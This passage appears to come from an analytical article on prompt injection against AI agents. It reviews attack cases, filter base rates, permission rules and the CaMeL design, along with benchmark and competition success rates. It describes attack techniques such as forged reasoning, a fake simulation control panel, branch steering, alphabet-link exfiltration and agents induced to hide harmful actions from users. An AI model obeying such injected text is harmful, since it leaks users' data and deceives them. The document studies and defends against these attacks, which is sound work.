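| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

No attack used more than five stages. The paper's table lists 22 that used at least four, although the figure is 21 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction. Only ZombAI and Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, achieved remote control through prompts alone. Some others used an injection to run ordinary malware, which then ran without the model.

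The table supports the claim that researchers now demonstrate longer attacks than in 2023, but it doesn't show that criminals use them. It is a selection of prominent cases, with only three from the first period, and newer products have more tools and storage to attack. The stage labels are also applied generously. For EchoLeak, Copilot's automatic mixing of outside mail with internal documents is counted as overcoming the model's restrictions, although the attack didn't have to get past a refusal.

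Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, which the survey's label of "incidents" can obscure. Its first example of a real financial loss is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, someone posed as an administrator and persuaded it to hand over $47,000. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to talk the agent into releasing its prize fund. The winner also used direct injection, sending the prompt straight to the agent rather than hiding it in a third person's email.

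## System designs and filters that limit what injected text can do

A company that builds an email assistant often can't retrain the model, but it controls the software around it. That software can check incoming text for planted instructions and the model's output for harmful actions. The company can also limit what the assistant can do, assuming that some attacks will succeed.

### Filters and the base-rate problem

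An input classifier is a separate model that scores incoming text for signs of an injection. An output classifier scores an answer or a tool call before the software acts on it. For the stranger's email, an input classifier scores a polite question about an invoice followed by an odd request. An output classifier can detect that the client list is about to go to an outside address, but it also needs the worker's request as input, because on another day she might want to send that file.

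Classifiers add little delay. In tests reported by *AttriGuard* (2026), agents with this kind of filter ran about as fast as undefended agents or faster. The main difficulty is that attacks are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless mail produces more false alarms than real ones. If $p$ is the share of emails that contain an attack, $t$ the share of attacks the filter catches and $f$ the share of clean emails it flags by mistake, then

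$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

The table uses invented figures to show the results of filtering a million emails if one in 10,000 contains an attack and the filter catches 95 per cent of attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Clean emails flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
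| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 5 | 100 | 48.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a filter that deleted flagged mail would remove about 105 genuine emails for every attack it stopped. Raising the threshold for flagging would save more genuine emails but let more attacks through.

An attacker can also keep rewording the email until a version gets past the filter. Willison (2025) says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that catching 95 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

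In November 2025, Anthropic published test results for its Claude browser extension, which scans all untrusted content with classifiers and changes Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and combined techniques already known to work. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
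|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The old safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and the way Claude responds to an alarm, so the classifiers may account for only part of the gain. The figures count individual attacks, so the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded could be much higher. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate, which makes it hard to judge how much the safeguards disrupt ordinary use. It says a success rate of about 1 per cent is still a meaningful risk.

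### Rules about combined permissions

A developer who expects some attacks to get through can limit the damage by restricting what the assistant may do. To avoid what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, the developer has to remove at least one of three things: private data, untrusted content or the way to send data out. Willison usually recommends removing the last, since an assistant without private data or incoming mail would be of little use to the office worker.

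The rule applies to the whole set of tools. A calendar tool and a web tool may each be safe alone but dangerous together, and users who connect tools through MCP often create combinations that no vendor has reviewed. A single tool can also supply all three ingredients, as in Willison's example of a GitHub connector that could read bug reports from strangers, access private code and publish changes.

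Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition, so the rule also covers an agent that could delete the worker's files but not send them anywhere.

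Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. With only B and C, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. With A and C, it can read mail from anyone but has no access to real data, as in a test account. With A and B, it can read the whole inbox, but it can write only to trusted recipients or must have a person check each draft. The third arrangement suits the office worker best, because the assistant could read the stranger's email but would be stopped from sending the stranger the list.

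An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. Meta describes an agent that browses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Its context window may still contain an instruction from a web page, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds.

The rule targets only the worst outcomes. Meta acknowledges that an agent following the rule can still give the user false information, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it.

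### A fixed plan and a reader without tools

Permission rules apply to the assistant as a whole. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, builds on this pattern. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress. The following example draws on the account in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026).

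Suppose the worker asks for a summary of her unread mail and wants to send the client list to Maria, a colleague whose address is in one of the messages.

1. The privileged model reads the worker's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any of the emails.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and labels them as coming from an untrusted source.
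3. The interpreter gives the emails to the quarantined model and asks for a summary. It stores the reply in a variable, a named container whose contents the privileged model never sees.
4. It asks the quarantined model for Maria's address and stores that in another variable.
5. It opens the client list, which has a label saying that only the firm's staff may read it.
6. Before it sends anything, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

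If the stranger's email contains an instruction to send him the client list, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But the model can only write text, which the interpreter stores in a variable. The program still contains a single send command, and nothing in the email can add another.

A cleverer stranger could write that Maria's address has changed and give his own. The quarantined model might then return the wrong address. The program would run as planned but send the client list to the stranger, so the dual-model pattern alone does not stop this attack. CaMeL can stop it at the last step, because the label on the list does not allow the stranger to read it.

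### How labels decide which calls may run

This method, which computer scientists call information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how it applies to agents. Every piece of data has one label for trust and another for its permitted readers. If the software makes a new piece of data $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ is untrusted if either source is, and

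$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

For example, if a summary combines a message for the worker and her manager with one for the whole firm, only the worker and her manager may receive the summary.

Two rules cover most practical cases. The first allows a call if only trusted data influenced the decision to make it and all the arguments that matter are trusted. The second allows data to leave if every recipient is a permitted reader. A call that sends data only has to satisfy one of these rules. Sending to the stranger's address fails both. Sending to Maria's real address fails the first, because the address came from an email, but satisfies the second, because she works for the firm. The assistant can therefore complete the worker's request without trusting the email.

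The labels do not verify that an address is correct. If an email replaced Maria's address with another employee's, the second rule would allow the call.

### Results and costs on AgentDojo

In published tests, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67 per cent on AgentDojo. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival design, compared CaMeL with an undefended agent, both using GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 30.7 per cent to zero, but task completion fell from 48.3 to 35.4 per cent.

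*CapLite* (2026) tested several designs on 15 models. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. CaMeL guarantees only that calls follow the plan and the policies, so an attack can still succeed through a call that both allow. *CapLite*'s own design let through no attacks and completed about 29 per cent of tasks. Three other designs completed more tasks, between 34.9 and 40.6 per cent under attack, but let through 214 to 676 attacks.

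CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. It used about 7.4 times as many tokens in *DRIFT*'s test and 3.3 times as many in *CapLite*'s. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task with GPT-4o. The models and counting methods differ, so these ratios are not directly comparable. *AttriGuard* reports that CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long to run. These comparisons come from researchers promoting other defences, who had less reason to tune CaMeL carefully, but all of them found substantial overhead.

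Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison is unfair because an undefended agent scores well when the test lets it act freely, whereas many real products require the user's approval before every important action. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need. The table shows their AgentDojo results with o3-mini, an OpenAI model. Fides is a Microsoft design similar to CaMeL, and Prudentia is a version of Fides that plans with access to the policies.

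| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals (%) | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 24.3 | 48.2 |
| Uses labels and asks only when a rule fails | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1 | about 17 |

On this measure, labels make an agent more useful because they show when it can safely act without asking. But no real users took part. The researchers counted the calls that failed a rule and assumed that a person would approve the calls made in harmless tasks and stop the malicious calls.

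### Extensions to longer plans and computer screens

CaMeL normally checks each tool call just before it runs, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before any tool runs. This check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a security team disconnects a computer. If a possible path through the program breaks a rule, the checker describes that path and the privileged model rewrites the plan. The checker can reject some safe plans because it may consider paths through loops that would never occur.

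*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents that exchange messages. It found that developers have to describe the format of each tool's results in advance, because the planner must write code to process results it will never see. Developers only have to do this once for each set of tools, but most tool descriptions don't include the result format.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because each click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use.

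It was also open to an attack that the researchers call branch steering. An advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, so that the model reading the screen finds a "close" button and the system clicks it, opening the attacker's site. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the attacker doesn't need an injected instruction to change it. Labels do little to prevent this, because the same click command can close a notice or open a malicious page.

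### What a fixed plan cannot prevent

The quarantined model still writes the summary of the worker's mail, so the stranger can make the summary describe his invoice as urgent or leave out a warning from the bank. The plan will still deliver that summary as intended. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary could also repeat a planted instruction, which the user might then carry out.

A fixed plan also works poorly when the instructions have to come from outside. If the worker says "do what the accountant's email asks", the privileged model cannot plan the steps without reading the email. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, judged that 34 of 41 published defences could not support tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent finds. That count somewhat understates what CaMeL can do, because its plans can include branches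 written in advance, though those branches cannot cover every request an accountant might make.

Fides lets the planner read such an email but treats everything in the planner's context as untrusted afterward, so important actions need approval. Prudentia can instead prompt the worker to endorse the email. If the email contains ten harmless tasks, the worker answers one question instead of ten. But if she endorses an email with a planted instruction, the system will treat that instruction as trusted too.

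The guarantees also assume that the user's request, the tools and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so Kolluri and colleagues exclude jailbreaks, direct injection and tool poisoning. Sources must be labeled correctly too. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) notes that attacks by insiders or from mislabeled sources still require a classifier to judge the content.

Data can also leak through the pattern of permitted actions. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and requests the same harmless page that many times. No request contains the number, but whoever runs the site can learn it by counting the requests. Limiting repetitions reduces this leak but doesn't remove it.

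### Asking the user

Meta's rule and the labelled designs both rely on the user to approve or reject actions that look unsafe. Approval works well if the questions are rare and clear, such as whether the worker wants to send the client list to an address outside the firm. If she approves dozens of harmless actions every day, she may stop reading the questions. Psychologists call this habituation, and it also affects ordinary security warnings.

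Willison reports an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user, would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands.

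People might be more careful with their own files than in a paid test, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its automatic check did better. Still, the result is poor enough to make frequent requests for approval a weak main defence. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking for approval, but doubts that it could stop every attack. For example, a software package could include instructions for the agent to run a helper program before its tests, and that program could steal the data.

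Approval also depends on which actions the developer considers risky. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without asking. Those messages could contain images from outside servers, so opening a message could leak links to the user's files. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval requests show where the data came from and who may read it, using labels the attacker can't change. They leave the design of these requests to future work.

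### What products had adopted by late 2026

Some major products had adopted parts of these designs by then, mainly limits on outgoing data. OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT users in June 2026. It uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement to restrict network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI says injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and make its answers wrong. The mode is optional, and OpenAI's head of security recommended it for people at higher risk. Willison notes that this implies the default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

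Anthropic let Claude's web fetch tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page the tool had already opened. This stopped attackers from having Claude build an address out of private data, but they could still use links to extract that data. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. His server recorded each link Claude followed, and he obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

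Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections only to listed domains, including Anthropic's own. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that an injection could make the agent upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

Other products isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. According to the security vendor Sophos, OpenClaw can run its tool calls in a container, a closed-off environment with limited access to files, but users have to turn this on. A container can protect other files on the computer, but not data the agent already has permission to read and send.

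Unlike CaMeL, none of these features combines a fixed plan with labels on every piece of data. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have both published designs that combine the two, but the results above come from benchmarks, not from products in daily use. Some companies may use such a design in their assistants without having announced it.

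## How often injections succeed against current models

No single percentage describes how often an email like the stranger's would get the office worker's assistant to send out the client list, because the result depends on how a vendor runs the test. Results vary widely even within Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards switched on.

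### What a success rate depends on

A test scenario usually combines a user's task, a place where the attacker can put text and the attacker's goal. The Opus 4.6 figures show how much the type of agent, the number of attempts and the safeguards can change the result.

An injection's success also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can see the user's conversation with the agent can reword an attack until it works, but one who only sends an email doesn't know what the user will ask or which model will read it. Some goals are also easier than others. Email assistants routinely mark messages as read, so an instruction to do that looks less odd than an instruction to send a client list to an unknown address.

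Developers also count successes in two ways, by attempt and by scenario. If an attacker makes 200 attempts on each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each, the success rate is 0.5 per cent by attempt but 100 per cent by scenario. The rate by attempt is relevant when a stranger sends a single email, and the rate by scenario when an attacker can keep trying.

### Benchmarks with fixed attacks

Many of the experiments above used InjecAgent, which tests a single step, or AgentDojo, which tests whole tasks. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks. Each attacked run pairs one of these tasks with an instruction planted in something the agent reads, such as the body of an email. Programs check separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal, since an agent can do both.

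The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight model developer Reflection, gives results for Beam and ten other models on AgentDojo's tasks, run in Reflection's own agent software. Every attack used the same template, a message written as if from the user that asks the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. Reflection also tested a short policy in the developer's prompt that told the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of 949 attacked runs.

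| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no policy | Attacks that succeeded, with policy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Beam | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5 | 5.2 |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4 | 1.1 |

A low rate can also mean that the agent often fails to complete tasks of any kind. Nemotron 3 Ultra followed only 1.2 per cent of injections without the policy, but it completed 60.8 per cent of the user's tasks when there was no attack. Most of the other models completed more than 80 per cent.

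Fixed attacks become less informative with age because they are public, so developers can train a model on the template or on similar messages. The injection success rate against DeepSeek fell from 17.9 per cent to zero between two versions of the same model, but the test can't show whether the newer version resists injections in general or only recognises this one. It also can't show whether the policy would work against an attacker who reworded the message in response. A similar warning failed to protect GPT-3 in 2022, though current models follow such warnings much better. Reflection says the results do not measure robustness to attackers who adapt.

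### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that avoided this problem by paying people to invent new attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded.

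Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents that use tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls part of a marketing message in the inbox and has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read.

The assistant also has to leave that email out of its summary. An attack counted as successful here only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply, whereas earlier benchmarks required only the action. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

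Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four belonged to a trial round). When enough people kept trying, even Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, failed in 13 of the 37.

The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. About 16 per cent of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53 per cent of those also passed the check on the reply, hence the 8.5 per cent success rate. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7 per cent of harmful actions passed that check, so the agent must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts, four times the published rate. Concealment matters if the worker could still undo the damage, as with an email marked as read, but much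 less for the client list, because the worker can't get the file back even if the assistant admits sending it.

Attacks succeeded 4.82 per cent of the time against tool-using agents, 3.13 per cent against computer-use agents and 2.51 per cent against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, the lower rate for coding reflects how the organisers built the scenarios rather than how safe coding agents are.

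More capable models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable. Attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi. The company that trained a model was a better predictor of its vulnerability, and the Claude and GPT families resisted attacks much better than most others. In Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 tests, the most capable GPT-3 model was the easiest to hijack, but that pattern no longer holds in general.

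### Attacks that work on several models

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53 per cent of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 per cent on Opus 4.5.

Attacks that had worked on a resistant model were much more likely to work on other models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the worker's assistant runs on therefore has reason to develop the email against the most resistant model available.

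Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That is plausible, but participant skill may explain at least part of the result more simply. Perhaps only skilled participants could beat Opus 4.5, and their attacks would work better on any model. Participants could also copy an attack that worked on one model and adapt it to another, which the paper acknowledges may exaggerate transfer.

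One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes in wording. It described the situation as a simulation and supplied a fake control panel. All 63 successful versions came from one participant. Across the competition, forged reasoning had the highest success rate of any general strategy, at 4.3 per cent of attempts. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models can mistake text written in their own reasoning style for their own conclusions. However, forged reasoning's lead over other strategies was small, and the organisers had switched off reasoning on most of the models.

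### Is the competition's rate an upper bound?

The researchers describe their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Participants had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They could read the conversation up to the point of the attack, they knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked companies to turn off any separate filters.

In other respects, the figures could be too low. They leave out harmful actions that the agent admitted to. They also count beginners' exploratory attempts as failures, as well as successful attempts that participants did not submit for judging. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants had not run out of working attacks when it ended. The rates are averages across all participants, and a skilled attacker with the same access would probably do better.

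Each attack also had only one official trial per model. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Small differences between two models' rates may therefore be due to chance.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite the result as evidence that such attacks can get past defences whose reported attack success rate is zero.

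The competition gave a smaller example with one of its 13 models, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with SecAlign. Successes against it began to rise faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants found a working strategy and reused it. A test that stopped at 1,000 attempts would not have shown this acceleration.

Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker called Shade, which it trains on attacks from its competitions. Reflection had Shade attack Beam up to 200 times in each of 85 scenarios based on real agent sessions. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade found a successful attack in most scenarios. On the fixed AgentDojo template, Beam had followed only 3.1 per cent of injections without the policy and 0.3 per cent with it.

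### Figures for models released in 2026

The most recent broad comparison comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. It uses a later Gray Swan benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The attackers' goals include stealing or destroying data and making unwanted payments. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding in one attempt and within 15. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reproduces Anthropic's chart. A dash means that neither source gives the number in its text.

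| Model | One attempt (%) | Within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9 |

Anthropic ran this comparison, and its models performed best. It tested Claude without additional safeguards and the other models through their public services, some of which may have had safeguards, so the set-up did not obviously favour Claude. But after the earlier competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models. If Anthropic made better use of that data than its competitors, part of its lead may be specific to the kinds of attack that Gray Swan's participants write. The 15 attempts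 also come from a fixed collection, so they don't represent an attacker who learns from each failure.

Luna was the least resistant of OpenAI's three models in Anthropic's test but the most resistant in OpenAI's own. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported in August that indirect injections succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts on Sol, 3.32 per cent on Terra and 2.94 per cent on Luna. Direct attacks on Sol, written by a model OpenAI had trained for the purpose, succeeded only about 0.05 per cent of the time, but that figure alone would badly understate the risk from incoming email, where injections are indirect.

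Companies' own reports are even harder to compare. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared those of four companies. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four types of agent. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single score of 0.963 out of 1 for resistance to known attacks through connected services, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. Google said that Gemini 3 resisted injections better but gave no number. Meta had tested a set of filters rather than a particular model, and on AgentDojo the filters cut successful attacks from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent.

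These results will date quickly. Gray Swan held further rounds of its competition between April and August 2026, and Reflection describes a new public contest against complete agent products. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra is much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model can get better at refusing forbidden requests without getting better at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email.

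### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in separate scenarios for each type of agent. The table gives the results with written reasoning turned on.

| Agent | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
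| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

The zero for Opus 5 in the last row applies only in auto mode, when probes check incoming text and a classifier checks outgoing actions. Without these safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.93 per cent of attempts, a higher rate than for the smaller Sonnet 5 but far lower than the 29.7 per cent for Mythos 5. The Decoder suggested, based on the zero, that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. But all three models scored zero in auto mode, so the safeguards account for the result at least as much as the model does.

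The success rate against a single model also depends on which safeguards are used. In May, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 per cent of browser attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. In July, it reported the same rate without safeguards but 0.08 per cent with auto mode. According to VentureBeat, a company that builds an email assistant directly on Anthropic's API gets neither set of protections and would have to add its own.

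If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, zero successes would still be compatible with a working attack in up to about 2.3 per cent of such tasks, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Anthropic also appears to have used the same attacks in May and July, since the 31.5 per cent figures match, in which case the attacks predate Opus 5's release. Attacks designed for Opus 5 with auto mode on would be a harder test. The coding result has a similar limit, because Shade had trained on earlier models.

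Still, the improvement is large. Without safeguards, injection attempts on the computer-use test succeeded 7.14 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.54 per cent against Opus 5, two models released about two months apart. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) says that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader doubted that the paper cited for the general claim proves it, and wrote that other architectures seem possible. The tests cover only specific cases, so they can't show whether general prevention is possible.

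### Why 15 attempts are not 15 times as dangerous

If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, $p$ is 0.2 per cent, so the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts should be $1 - 0.998^{15}$, or about 3.0 per cent. Anthropic reports 2.0 per cent. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even a true value of 0.15 per cent would give 2.2 per cent. Other models show the same pattern. The table also includes Opus 4.5's results on an older Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

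| Model | One attempt (%) | Number of attempts | Expected if independent (%) | Reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 15 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 99.2 | 63.0 |

The most likely reason is that scenarios, like the requests in jailbreak tests, differ in difficulty. If scenario $s$ has its own success rate $p_s$ and there are $S$ scenarios, the average chance of a success within $k$ attempts is

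$$P_k = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \left[ 1 - (1 - p_s)^k \right]$$

Suppose attacks on Opus 5 never work in 27 of the 28 scenarios and succeed 5.6 per cent of the time in the other. The average success rate for a single attempt is $5.6 / 28$, or 0.2 per cent. Within 15 attempts, the attacker has a 57.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the weak scenario and no chance in the others, so the average is $57.9 / 28$, or 2.1 per cent. These invented rates come very close to the reported figures. Other combinations could fit, but their success rates would also have to be uneven across scenarios.

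Anthropic's other tests show this clustering directly. In computer use, the 0.54 per cent success rate came from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. On the same assumption, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios, instead of the actual 13, and in about 41 of the 129 browser scenarios, instead of 11.

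Similar attacks also tend to fail together. Participants often submit many versions of one template, as one did with the fake control panel. If the first version fails against a model, a slightly reworded copy is less likely to succeed than the average success rate suggests.

Clustering means that most users face less risk than the average and a few face much more. The worker's risk depends mostly on whether her assistant's tools and tasks resemble those in one of the weak scenarios. An attacker who learns which assistants fit those scenarios can concentrate on them.

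### A small rate over a million exposures

At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, a million attempts would produce about 2,000 successes. An attempt here means a model reading an injection as good as those in Gray Swan's collection, in a situation like the ones tested. This rarely happens in ordinary web browsing. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on only about eight pages in a million, most of them pranks or attempts to block crawlers. If an assistant read a million random pages, the expected number of successes would be about 0.016, even if all eight injections were as strong as Gray Swan's.

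If the stranger runs a deliberate campaign and emails a million people whose assistants run on Opus 5 without further safeguards, he can expect about 2,000 client lists, provided each assistant reads his message. If he sends each person 15 different attacks, he could expect about 20,000 at the reported rate of 2.0 per cent, though repeated attempts would also make it more likely that someone notices.

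The actual number could be far from either figure, because many of those people may use the same product. In the example with one weak scenario, about 56,000 of the stranger's million single emails would succeed if they all went to a product resembling that scenario, and none would succeed if the product resembled any of the other 27.
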